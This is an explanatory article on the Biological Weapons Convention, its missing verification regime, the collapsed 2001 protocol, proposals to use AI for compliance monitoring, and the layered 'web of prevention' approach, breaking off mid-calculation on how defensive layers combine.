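# The web of prevention: how biological weapons are controlled without inspections, and whether AI governance is taking the same path

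## What the Biological Weapons Convention bans and what it leaves out

The Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty under which 189 states have renounced biological weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The Convention set up no inspectorate and no international agency that could run one. Over the half-century since, governments, companies and scientists have added other safeguards, including export controls, criminal laws, laboratory rules and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Specialists call these measures a web of prevention.

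### Weapon and vaccine from the same equipment

A biological weapon generally has two parts, a weaponized agent and a means of delivering it, according to the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The agent may be a disease-causing organism, such as a bacterium, virus or fungus. It may also be a toxin, meaning a poison that an animal, plant or microbe makes, or a synthetic equivalent. An attacker could infect cattle or crops to cause food shortages, or use a toxin to kill one politician.

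A dangerous germ in a freezer is only part of a weapon. UNODA's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), an introduction to the treaty, reports that a number of experts still see considerable scientific and practical hurdles between having an agent and spreading it effectively, especially for groups without state backing. UNODA's toolkit describes biological weapons as relatively easy to develop, move and conceal, but the comparison is with other weapons of mass destruction. A biological weapon could be much easier to develop than a nuclear bomb and still be very difficult.

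Biological weapons work is easy to conceal mainly because of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge, equipment and material serve peaceful and hostile ends. Manufacturers make vaccines, antibiotics and food ingredients in fermenters, vessels for growing microbes under controlled conditions, and a weapons programme would use them to grow its agent. A scientist who wants to test a vaccine usually needs the disease-causing strain to test it against. Growing, purifying and storing a microbe takes the same skills for either purpose. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need material made in large and unusual plants. Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, drew that contrast in a 2006 newspaper article that Feakes, Rappert and McLeish (2007) quote in *A Web of Prevention*. He wrote that biological expertise would be open to millions of people and needed no special-purpose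 facilities. A treaty therefore could not outlaw the equipment or the organisms without outlawing much of medicine.

### How the treaty came about, and where the inspectors went

The Convention descends from the Geneva Protocol, which governments signed in June 1925. The Protocol forbids the use of chemical and "bacteriological" weapons in war but allows states to own them. For this reason Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, call the Convention, unlike the Protocol, a true disarmament treaty. Several states ratified the Protocol with reservations, some of them about retaliating with the same weapons, and UNODA concludes that these reservations reduced the ban on use to a promise not to use the weapons first.

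After the Second World War, diplomats discussed chemical and biological weapons together, and for many years they made no progress. In 1968 the United Kingdom proposed separating the two and dealing with biological weapons first. The Soviet Union and many neutral and non-aligned countries objected. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation in Washington, the Soviet Union argued that a new treaty should cover both kinds of weapons because the Geneva Protocol and UN General Assembly resolutions had treated them together.

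President Richard Nixon shifted the talks on 25 November 1969 by announcing that the United States would give up biological weapons unconditionally, destroy its stocks and convert the factories to peaceful work. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins. States usually negotiate a treaty before they disarm. In a passage reproduced by CISSM (2019), the security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, Meselson and colleagues remark that here a major possessor renounced a whole class of weapons with no prior agreement. The Soviet Union changed its position in March 1971 and proposed its own draft on biological weapons alone. That August the two superpowers introduced separate drafts with identical wording, and the General Assembly approved the resulting text in December.

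The British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, as CISSM recounts. Moscow's reluctance is unsurprising, since it resisted foreign inspectors on its territory in most arms talks of the period. The order of events suggests that Washington went along because it had already decided to disarm. It gave up nothing further by signing, and any restraint the treaty placed on others was a gain even if nobody checked. That reasoning holds only if cheating by the other side does not matter much, and the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret programme.

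Deleting the research ban left a second gap. The convention's prohibitions start at development, so states may do a good deal of laboratory work on dangerous pathogens without violating it.

### Article I and the general purpose criterion

Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include preventing disease and protecting against it. The ban also covers any weapon, equipment or delivery system designed for using these agents and toxins in war or for other hostile ends.

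Under the convention, whether an agent is legal depends on its purpose, type and quantity, not on a list of germs. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Botulinum toxin, for example, is an extremely potent bacterial poison, but it is legal in the minute doses doctors inject to relax muscles that contract uncontrollably.

- A drug company that holds enough toxin to supply its patients is within the law, because the type and the amount both fit a medical purpose.
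- A defence laboratory that keeps a little to test an antitoxin is also within the law, since protection counts as a peaceful purpose.
- If a government piles up far more than its hospitals, vaccine makers and laboratories could ever use, it is in breach, even if it has never built a bomb to put the toxin in.
- If it designs a shell to scatter the toxin over troops, the shell is a breach in its own right. The allowance for types and quantities covers agents and toxins only.

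A rule of this kind can cover new technology without amendment. Article I of the 1972 convention applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it would cover an organism designed on a computer next year. But identifying an agent isn't enough to establish a violation. An outsider who finds botulinum toxin in a military laboratory has to ask how much there is and what it is for, and the people best placed to answer are the ones under suspicion. Defensive research is the hardest case, because a laboratory that wants to know how bad an attack could be may end up doing some of an attacker's work.

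Article I does not explicitly prohibit the use of biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol already did, and Article VIII of the Convention preserves states' obligations under the Protocol. UN documents describe the Convention as "effectively" prohibiting use, which is reasonable because a state cannot use a weapon that it has neither made nor acquired.

### What the other articles ask of states

Article II gave the first members nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy their weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes. The articles after it cover anyone who might assist a new programme, conceal one or be harmed by one.

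**Article III** forbids a party to transfer the banned items "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly, or to help any state, group of states or international organisation make or get them. "Any recipient" includes terrorist groups and private companies as well as governments. This article is the main basis for export controls on biological equipment.

**Article IV** requires each party to take whatever national measures are necessary to prohibit and prevent these activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The Convention binds states, so its ban reaches individuals through these national measures. Each government chooses its own. UNODA points out that the Convention, unlike its chemical counterpart, does not require a party to set up a national authority to administer the rules and monitor compliance at home. A government can pass anything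 from a detailed criminal code backed by a licensing office to very little law at all, and no international official will inspect the result.

**Article V** commits the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving problems. Under a procedure agreed at later conferences, a government that suspects another can ask for a formal consultative meeting. Governments have seldom done so. UnHerd (2022), a British opinion site, counted two cases in the treaty's history: Cuba's 1997 accusation of a biological attack by the United States and a meeting that Russia called in September 2022. The accuser can present its case at such a meeting but gains no right to enter a laboratory, and neither does anyone else.

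**Article VI** is the closest thing to enforcement in the Convention. A party that finds another in breach may complain to the UN Security Council, with all the evidence it has, and every party undertakes to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. But the complaining state needs evidence before it can get the investigation that might produce it. The article is also weakest against the states most able to break the rules, because the Council's five permanent members, all parties to the Convention, can each veto a decision to investigate.

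**Article VII** requires parties to provide or support assistance to another party that requests it, if the Security Council decides that a violation has exposed that party to danger. A disease could spread before the Council votes. Arms Control Law's *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’* traces the provision to the British working paper of 1968 and notes that it was dropped from the draft at one point.

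Under **Article X**, parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and to apply the treaty in a way that does not hamper economic or technological development. For many developing countries, this was a large part of the bargain. It is in tension with Article III, because the fermenter one government wants for a vaccine plant is the same fermenter another government hesitates to sell. No one has the authority to decide where the line between the two duties falls. *BWC Article X*, a 2025 preprint, finds that without a protocol or an institution, each state interprets for itself the scope of the Article X duty and even the standard for complying with it. The dispute continues. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from the meetings in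 Geneva, describes transfer controls as one of the most difficult issues over the years, with exporters guarding their right to decide and importers trying to limit refusals.

### What the nuclear and chemical treaties have

The biological convention's gaps are easier to judge beside the two treaties usually mentioned with it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that states without nuclear weapons are not building them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check compliance. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared both bodies with the biological treaty to find lessons for AI agreements. The chemical figures below come from the OPCW's budget decision (2025). The information on the biological convention's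 small staff and declarations comes from a background document for a UN conference, the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological…* (2025).

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | IAEA | OPCW | None; a support unit of four staff |
| Declarations | Compulsory, on nuclear material and sites; inspectors check them | Compulsory, on relevant chemicals and plants; inspectors check them | Yearly confidence-building measures, which nobody checks; a record 113 parties reported on 2024 |
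| Inspections | Yes, with findings going to a board that can refer a state to the Security Council | Yes; 210 routine industry inspections approved for 2026, and 241 for 2027 | None |
| Yearly budget | Several hundred million euros | €82.9 million in 2026, of which €33.2 million for verification | Just over $2.1 million |

The OPCW's verification budget alone is more than fifteen times the Convention's whole budget. Four states have signed the Convention without ratifying it (Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria), and four have done neither (Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel). Cost does not explain why these states stay out, since UNODA estimates that Chad would contribute 64 dollars a year and Israel just under 12,000. Membership is still growing slowly, with Comoros joining in February 2025 and Kiribati that May.

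Inspectors can also fail to detect or prevent violations. Iran's secret nuclear work came to light in 2002 because an exiled opposition group exposed it, and Syria used chemical weapons despite the OPCW. But the right to inspect may matter as much for settling suspicions as for raising them. After the Iranian disclosure, the IAEA sent inspectors and found Iran in breach, and its report to the Security Council led to sanctions. When defectors exposed the Soviet biological programme, no comparable body existed to investigate their account.

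Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of verification has undermined the Convention's effectiveness. Guthrie accepts that the treaty lacks institutions and formal verification, but puts more weight on the fact that biological weapons did not become widespread in the way many commentators feared. CBW Events gives the Convention a major part of the credit for this. How much it deserves is hard to know, since armies may have avoided germs partly because they are awkward weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the parties on 7 December 2026 that the treaty has helped to prevent catastrophe for more than fifty years but provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

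The parties to the Convention tried to add inspections through a separate protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001. That left the Convention and the measures around it, which are carried out by customs officers, DNA companies, laboratory safety committees and professional societies, most of them alongside other work. Feakes and colleagues trace the case for such measures to the belief that the problem has no single solution. That belief may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether measures scattered among states, firms and scientists can substitute for inspections.

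## Can compliance with a biological weapons ban be verified?

The Convention's lack of inspectors is a serious loss only if inspectors could tell a weapons programme from ordinary biology. Governments and scientists have argued for more than thirty years about whether they could. Some of the disagreement is a misunderstanding, because people use the word "verification" for several different activities.

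### What verification is, and what would make it good

Verification means gathering evidence, under agreed rights such as inspection, and deciding whether a state is keeping its obligations. The Georgetown Security Studies Review similarly describes a standing verification regime as an agreed process for collecting data, analysing it and following up. Inspectors have a right to evidence that the host state might prefer to withhold.

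If a government puts its vaccine plant's budget and research papers online, that is transparency, and outsiders learn only what the government chooses to release. If it describes the plant on a yearly form that it exchanges with other states, that is a confidence-building measure. Verification begins when inspectors can enter the plant, compare the production records with what they see, and report whether the two agree. In an investigation of alleged use, investigators start from sick people or a strange outbreak and try to determine whether somebody released the disease on purpose, so they can show that a weapon existed only after an attack.

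Four tests help in judging a verification system: the chance of detecting a violation, the time detection takes, the number of false alarms, and how far inspectors intrude on the host. To illustrate the first two, suppose states declare 1,000 laboratories and plants, and inspectors visit 100 of them at random each year. One site hides weapons work, and a visit there has a 30 percent chance of exposing it. The chance of catching the violator in any one year is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent. Over ten years it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, about 26 percent.

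That may be too slow. Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, put the time needed to weaponize a pathogen at two to three years, and the imaginary inspectors have only about a 9 percent chance of catching the guilty site within three. If they also wrongly find 2 percent of innocent sites suspicious, they will accuse about two innocent sites a year and can expect to catch the guilty one about once in 33 years. They could improve these odds by visiting more often, taking samples and reading more records, but these measures would take up the host's time and expose more of its secrets. Intelligence that points inspectors to the right building would help far more than extra random visits.

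In 1988 Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, gave an influential definition of effective verification. He said it must reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Verification can meet that standard even if inspectors miss a good deal of minor cheating. Much of the dispute over biological weapons is about whether minor cheating stays minor. It is also hard to judge how well verification deters cheating, since a 26 percent chance of exposure would deter some governments and not others.

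### The case that it cannot be done, with the replies

Some specialists increasingly believe that true verification of the Convention may be impossible, according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Their arguments, some stronger than others, are based on several features of biology and the biotechnology industry.

One obstacle to verification is that the facilities can be small. Koblentz cites an estimate by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that a simple fermentation plant able to make biological agents would cost $10 million. Nerve-agent plants cost tens of millions, and plants that make the material for nuclear bombs cost hundreds of millions. In 1999 the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent only $1.6 million building a small facility that could have produced agents. Satellites cannot identify a building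 like that. But production is a small part of a military programme. An army that plans to rely on a weapon also has to test it, work out how to deliver it and protect its own troops, all of which employs people and leaves records. Koblentz also reports that American intelligence put the cost of Iraq's programme at $100–200 million, and a programme of that size is much harder to hide. This argument is weaker for a state that wants only enough agent for sabotage.

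Sceptics also point out that there may be no stockpile to find. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of material, so a shortfall is itself evidence. But microbes reproduce, so a government could keep a small culture and grow more when needed, and a missing sample might mean nothing. Inspectors therefore can't verify compliance by counting material. They can still look for other evidence, such as work on munitions or production capacity with no plausible customer, because Article I prohibits development and production as well as stockpiling. UN inspectors in Iraq, for example, noticed that the country had imported far more growth medium than its hospitals could have used.

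A laboratory can also clean up before inspectors arrive, perhaps faster than a chemical plant could. The sceptics are on strong ground here, especially if the host gets several days' notice. But cleaning doesn't remove all the evidence. Staff remember what they did, purchase records have to match the work, and genetic traces can survive. A host that closes and cleans one wing just before a visit will also attract suspicion, though that wouldn't prove a violation.

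Commercial secrecy is a separate difficulty, which has more to do with the harm inspections could cause firms than with whether inspectors would find anything. A firm's microbial strains and growing conditions may be worth more than its buildings, and it has reason to fear visitors from a competitor's country. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, under which the host may cover equipment or restrict entry to some rooms if it offers other evidence of compliance. Drug companies already open their plants to health regulators, but they get permission to sell a product in return, and arms inspectors have nothing comparable to offer.

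The most fundamental objection to verification is dual use. Fluegel writes that an observer "cannot immediately distinguish" legitimate research from a covert weapons programme. That is true, but inspectors can check over time whether the quantities, staff, secrecy and destination of the product fit the stated purpose. Richard Guthrie notes in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that many analysts consider the general purpose criterion essential to working out how states might verify the treaty's prohibitions. Compulsory declarations would also help. If states had to declare every site of a certain kind, an undeclared site would be a breach whatever its purpose, and inspectors would not have to establish intent.

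Defensive research remains hard to verify, because inspectors could see everything in a declared defence laboratory and still disagree about whether the work there was legal. It seems that no system could guarantee the absence of biological weapons programmes. But a system that made large programmes riskier and more expensive looks feasible, and the parties spent the 1990s trying to design one.

### VEREX and the draft protocol

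In 1991, a review conference set up a group of technical experts, known as VEREX, which met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible verification measures. Some needed no travel, such as surveying scientific publications, exchanging declarations and studying satellite images. Others required people on site to interview staff, examine key equipment, audit records, take samples or monitor continuously. For each measure, the experts considered what information it would yield, whether it could distinguish banned activity from permitted activity, how much it would cost and how far it would compromise confidentiality. They found that no single measure would be sufficient, but some, especially in combination, could strengthen the Convention.

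In September 1994 a special conference accepted the report and created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding instrument. The group's mandate, reproduced in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024), called for measures that were "reliable, cost effective, non-discriminatory and as non-intrusive as possible". The most reliable measures tend to be the most intrusive, so a negotiator could use this wording to defend almost any position.

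Negotiations ran from 1995 to 2001. That spring the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a compromise text for a protocol, an additional treaty that parties to the Convention could join. It had these main elements:

- Each state would declare its biodefence programmes, its highest-containment laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other sites, including some that worked with listed pathogens.
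- Staff of a new international organisation would visit randomly chosen declared sites to check that the declarations were accurate. Other visits could clear up doubts about a particular declaration.
- A state that suspected another could request an investigation of a facility, or of an outbreak that looked deliberate.

Under the biological protocol, a facility investigation would have gone ahead only if a majority of the organisation's executive council voted for it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. An accused state with enough allies on the council would therefore have had a better chance of blocking inspectors under the protocol. The protocol also included a committee on peaceful cooperation, which mattered to developing countries, and rules to protect confidential information.

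### Why the United States rejected it

In July 2001 Ambassador Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, rejected both the protocol's text and the approach behind it. He argued that the traditional method of arms control, which combined declarations with routine and challenge inspections, had worked for many other weapons but would not work for biological ones. He said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a state that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

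The most detailed answer came from the University of Bradford. Graham Pearson had run Porton Down, the British chemical and biological defence establishment, for ten years and served as a British expert at VEREX. At Bradford he led a project that supplied diplomats with dozens of papers on the protocol. Malcolm Dando took part, and he and Simon Whitby look back on the project in their article. The title of a Bradford paper from August 2001 called the American decision "A Huge Mistake based on Illogical Assessments".

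Pearson's group denied that the protocol simply copied the chemical treaty. As Dando and Whitby recount, the group accepted that the two had the same basic structure but argued that the negotiators had adapted the details to biological agents and to the facilities that mattered most. They had also built on the yearly declarations that parties had already agreed to make. This is a fair answer to the charge of copying, but it doesn't show that the adapted version would have worked.

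More surprisingly, the group said the protocol had never aimed at verification. It was meant to make relevant activities more open, so that over the years states would become more confident in one another's compliance. This concedes part of Mahley's case. If nobody expected the protocol to verify compliance, its failure to do so was a poor reason to reject it, but governments could hardly present it as verification either. The remaining disagreement was whether visits to declared sites would make anyone more confident, since a cheating state would presumably keep its weapons work somewhere else. Even so, honest states would have had a way to answer accusations, and a secret site would have been illegal simply for being undeclared.

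Mahley objected that the protocol was too weak to catch cheats and yet intrusive enough to endanger secrets. These objections are compatible, because a foreign official could learn something valuable about a vaccine process during a visit and still learn nothing about a weapons laboratory in another city. The American government also had unusually large interests to protect, with a big biotechnology industry and an active biodefence programme. Foreign visitors would have asked awkward questions about places like the $1.6 million facility that Koblentz describes.

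Mahley's own later account makes it less likely that the United States had carefully studied verification and found it impossible. In reflections from 2010 that Dando and Whitby quote, he wrote that the protocol was never a priority for senior political leaders in Washington. Government agencies did enough work to show what was wrong with other countries' proposals, but nobody tried to develop better ones. Dando and Whitby conclude that the United States carried out no serious study of alternatives. They have close ties to the project they are defending, but their evidence on this point comes from Mahley, who delivered the US rejection.

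Feakes and colleagues report that a number of other states also opposed the text, though more quietly than the United States. Dando and Whitby add that some governments that had seemed to be delaying the negotiations later became keen advocates of verification. They could support it at little risk because the United States had already blocked it.

Feakes and colleagues also point out that the parties could have built up controls through partial agreements. Instead they followed the model of a single comprehensive treaty, and during the 1990s they worked on little else. When the talks failed, few people in any government had an overview of the other measures against biological weapons. Dando and Whitby draw a different lesson from the same events. They believe the Convention's weakness has wasted two decades, and that strengthening it will eventually require declarations, visits and inspections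 after all.

The American position softened in 2022, when the US delegation told a review conference that the parties needed to explore what might work, "yes, including possible verification measures".

### The AI verification proposal of 2025

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave no details. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post on The Trench by a specialist who has attended the Convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that the subject took up less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech and that the White House published no plan.

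According to Fluegel, Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel urged the other parties to act on the political signal and worry less about the technology, which was sensible advice after two decades of American resistance. But by early December Fluegel had seen no further action from the United States, which submitted no working paper to that month's meetings in Geneva.

It held a lunchtime event there on 15 December instead. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, said AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, trace the source of an attack and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He conceded that it might eventually support verification. The Trench reports that he returned to verification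 in his last paragraph without mentioning AI. The speakers avoided audience questions about how to test such a system or maintain trust in it.

Little in the diplomacy since then suggests that a verification system is coming. All sides accept that the 2027 review conference should create a new group on compliance and verification. CBW Events reports that in February 2026 the United States proposed limiting that group's work on verification to Articles I and II, which many delegations resisted, and that in August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". When the August session opened, the only working paper submitted was from Iran and concerned attacks on medical and biological facilities.

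### What new monitoring tools could add

Fluegel suggests that AI could scan publicly available information for hints of covert programmes. The NTI welcomed Trump's announcement and pointed to its own use of machine learning against nuclear proliferation. In biology, the sources might include research papers, purchasing notices, job advertisements and satellite images. VEREX had already considered surveys of publications and satellite images in the early 1990s. Software can do this work on a far larger scale and in many languages, without the suspected state's permission.

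Monitoring at this scale also produces false alarms. If software screened a million biology papers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the innocent ones, analysts would have about 10,000 papers to investigate, and a secret weapons programme might have published none of them. Analysts can also look for gaps, such as a group of scientists who suddenly stop publishing, but people also stop because they change jobs or run out of money. Open-source monitoring therefore seems most useful for deciding where to ask questions, and someone still needs the right to ask them and get answers.

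Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, similarly call for purpose-built systems that outsiders can audit. They argue that AI can assist analysts but cannot replace human judgment in decisions about compliance, and that the legitimacy of such systems depends on multilateral cooperation. The need for cooperation is a serious obstacle to a system "that everyone can trust", because an accused government will ask who trained the model and on whose data. DiEuliis, in *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that people could manipulate AI systems to obscure activity or distort data, so the same technology might help a determined cheat.

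Other proposals would put the tools inside laboratories. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026) considers using AI to monitor laboratory activity, as well as distributed ledgers, which are shared digital records that are hard to alter unnoticed. A technician could still enter false information in a ledger, and a government would have to agree to install the equipment.

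In microbial forensics, scientists compare a microbe's genome with samples from known sources, looking for small differences that link it to a particular stock. The best-known case followed the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected seventeen, according to Koblentz. American investigators traced the spores to a flask in a US Army laboratory. A committee of the US National Academies later reviewed the work and concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

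Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat attribution as a form of deterrence, reasoning that attackers have more to fear if they expect investigators to identify the source. Attribution could therefore discourage use even if it did little to expose a hidden programme. In peacetime compliance checks, a genome can show which organism was in a laboratory and perhaps where it came from, but it gives much weaker evidence of what the staff meant to do with it. Investigators also need a sample to compare, and without a right to enter the laboratory, they might well get their first one from a patient.

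## What a web of prevention is

A web of prevention consists of layers, such as export control and the screening of DNA orders, that should complement one another. Specialists developed the idea before the protocol talks collapsed in 2001, and at first they expected it to include verification. Since then, some still treat the other layers as support for verification, while others have proposed them as a replacement.

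### From deterrence to prevention

In 1993 Graham Pearson, then head of Porton Down, proposed a "web of deterrence" against chemical and biological weapons. Feakes and colleagues trace the phrase to nuclear strategy. In 1967 NATO dropped its threat of massive nuclear retaliation and planned instead to answer an attack at whatever level seemed appropriate, from conventional forces up to strategic nuclear weapons. Writers on strategy later described this as a seamless web of deterrence.

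Pearson's starting point was that "no arms-control regime is guaranteed to be wholly effective", so governments needed other measures alongside it. His web had four elements:

- chemical and biological arms control that was comprehensive, global and verifiable
- broad monitoring and control of exports
- effective defences and protection against an attack
- determined national and international responses to anyone who acquired or used the weapons

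These elements all affect a government's decision whether to start a weapons programme. Export controls make the programme slower and more expensive. Vaccines and protective equipment reduce what the weapon could achieve, and the prospect of sanctions or military action gives the government more to lose if it is caught. That prospect does little to deter a government that expects to keep its programme hidden, and Pearson's scheme relied on verifiable arms control for much of the detection.

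British policy was similar. A 1993 defence white paper said that a web of measures could restrict violators' "room for manoeuvre", and by 1999 the Ministry of Defence was describing four pillars: arms control, preventing supply, deterring use and defending against use.

By the late 1990s Pearson had moved to the University of Bradford and renamed his idea a "web of reassurance". The Cold War was over, and he thought the public wanted to know that governments could protect it from rogue states and terrorists. The new version covered how laboratories handle and store dangerous pathogens and who may buy them, and it called for response plans that people had practised. Its first element was now a strong international and national prohibition regime, no longer described as "verifiable", at least in the summary by Feakes and colleagues. The omission does not mean much, because Pearson was campaigning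 for the protocol at the time, and Dando and Whitby report that he always saw the protocol as one element of the layered system.

The name "web of prevention" came from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which protects and assists victims of armed conflict. The ICRC had campaigned against poison gas in 1918. In September 2002 it issued a public appeal about the hostile use of biotechnology, partly because of the deadlock over the Convention. Peter Herby, who headed its work on weapons, said the world could not wait for the deadlock to end, according to Swissinfo's *ICRC targets biological weapons*.

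The appeal, printed in the ICRC's *Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity* (2002), addressed scientists, doctors and companies as well as governments. It asked governments to join the treaties, pass strict national laws, prosecute offenders and improve the monitoring of infectious disease. It asked scientists and companies to submit potentially dangerous research to independent review, adopt codes of conduct and supervise people with access to sensitive technologies. Pearson had written mainly about what governments could do to other governments, whereas the ICRC asked a much larger group of people to see the problem as partly their responsibility.

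In its August 2003 brochure *Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity*, the ICRC complained that those who could help "too often focus on only one aspect of the solution", such as the Convention or laboratory safety, and seldom act together. It defined the web of prevention as the "broad and integrative approach" that all of them should take. Elsewhere it has described the web as a global network of people involved in the life sciences. So the term can mean a way of working or a group of people, though most later writers use it to mean a set of measures.

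The ICRC explained the idea by comparing it with fire prevention. A city has building codes, smoke alarms, a fire brigade and laws against arson, and it still needs the alarms even if the brigade is good. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but most fires start by accident, whereas someone who wants a weapon can look for gaps in the safeguards.

The US National Academies used the same comparison in a 2006 report that called for a "web of protection". Its committee could not envision a "silver bullet" against the malevolent use of new technologies, and said its recommendations complemented and reinforced one another. A year later Brian Rappert and Caitríona McLeish edited the book that Feakes and colleagues introduce. The book concentrates on the governance of research, on the grounds that international law had already banned the weapons, so attention should turn to the science and technology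 that go into them. Feakes and colleagues do not much mind whether people speak of a web, a regime or a network, as long as the elements are in place. They admit that the book gives too little coverage to initiatives centred outside the West.

The University of Bradford's *Biosecurity* (2011) says the ICRC coined the term "web of prevention", while Dando and Whitby call Pearson the originator of the idea. Both can be right, since Pearson described the idea nine years before the ICRC named it.

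In 2021, Pearson returned to the subject in a review with Novossiolova, Whitby and another colleague. *The vital importance of a web of prevention for effective biosafety* extended the web to accidents and natural outbreaks. The web's biosecurity half, aimed at deliberate misuse, consists of the ban on biological and toxin weapons, export controls, counter-terrorism, and the physical security and management of dual-use research. Its biosafety half covers human, animal and plant health, food safety, the protection of biodiversity from modified organisms, and the safe handling and transport of pathogens.

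There is a practical case for joining the halves. Doctors facing a new outbreak often cannot tell at first whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate, and the same laboratories and hospitals have to respond either way. But joining them also makes the concept looser. A web that includes food safety and biodiversity contains many measures with only a slight or indirect effect on weapons programmes, and counting them all could make the defences look more extensive than they are.

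### Complement or substitute?

After the protocol failed and terrorists attacked the United States in September 2001, governments launched many initiatives to intercept shipments, secure dangerous materials, prepare health services and pass national laws. Pearson's web had included most of these measures, but it had also included verifiable arms control, which the new web did not.

*Arms Control without Arms Control* (Roberts, 2003), a paper for a US Air Force research institute, makes the plainest argument that this was acceptable. Roberts considered it virtually impossible to detect a biological weapons programme, even with very intrusive inspections. He proposed a "seamless web" of international cooperation; NATO had used the word "seamless" earlier. The web would draw on the World Health Organization (WHO), Interpol, customs officials, NATO, exporters' groups and the tracking of terrorist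 money. He expected these measures together to have a much better chance than the protocol of stopping, detecting or rolling back illegal programmes.

Roberts wanted to replace the protocol's system of declarations and routine visits but keep the Convention itself. He valued its ban and wanted governments to confront those who broke it. He also left room for some kinds of investigation. The alternatives President George W. Bush put forward in October 2001, which Roberts treats as a blueprint, included a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks and another for handling doubts about compliance.

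Roberts's argument is stronger against terrorists than against states. Visits to declared vaccine plants would hardly have exposed the sender of the anthrax letters, while tighter control of laboratory stocks might have made the crime harder. But Interpol and the WHO need governments' permission to work, and a government with a secret weapons programme would not invite them in. The layers he recommended were also far from complete. A study he cites found national laws implementing the Convention in only 14 of its 146 member states.

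Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, written while the review conference was suspended in 2002, describes the American package as useful but inadequate. National laws would differ, producing an "uneven patchwork" with gaps that terrorists could exploit. Because the package relied mostly on national legislation, it would do little about governments that were themselves violating the treaty. According to the article, states were also unlikely to accept UN investigators on their territory without a binding agreement. In the early 1980s, the governments accused of using chemical and toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan had kept UN experts away from the alleged sites, and the investigations were inconclusive.

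The ICRC's position was closer to Pearson's. Its *Report on "Biotechnology, Weapons and Humanity"* (2003) said that each preventive measure was necessary and none sufficient, and it proposed a declaration by government ministers to "complement and reinforce" work under the Convention. The ICRC had said in its appeal that it deeply regretted the failure to agree on a way of monitoring compliance. Herby (2003), in *Biotechnology, Weapons and War*, likewise complained that governments were not worried enough to give the Convention real monitoring powers. The ICRC wanted both treaty monitoring and a wider web of measures, and went ahead with the part that did not require a treaty. Its brochure made this position less clear by calling the web "the only effective approach", which an opponent of inspections could have quoted.

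The 2021 review's position on verification is less clear. It doesn't include verification among its seven elements or its main recommendations, which are to get more states to join treaties, link the various international negotiations, create forums that include industry and academia, and coordinate the measures within each country. Yet three of its four authors had worked on Bradford's campaign to strengthen the Convention. Two of them, Dando and Whitby, were still arguing for inspections in 2024, when they called the Convention a central but still weak element of the web. The review probably lists the measures that exist rather than all the ones its authors want. Still, a reader new to the web of prevention would not learn from it that verification, originally the first element, had been left out.

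Few of the people who developed the idea of a web of prevention proposed it in writing as a substitute for verification. It became one in practice because governments built the other layers but could not agree on verification.

### How layers combine

The appeal of a web lies in simple arithmetic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone trying to make a biological weapon has to get past three layers, which stop 50, 40 and 30 percent of attempts. Suppose also that they are independent, so that getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next. The share of attempts that succeed is then

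0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, or 21 percent.

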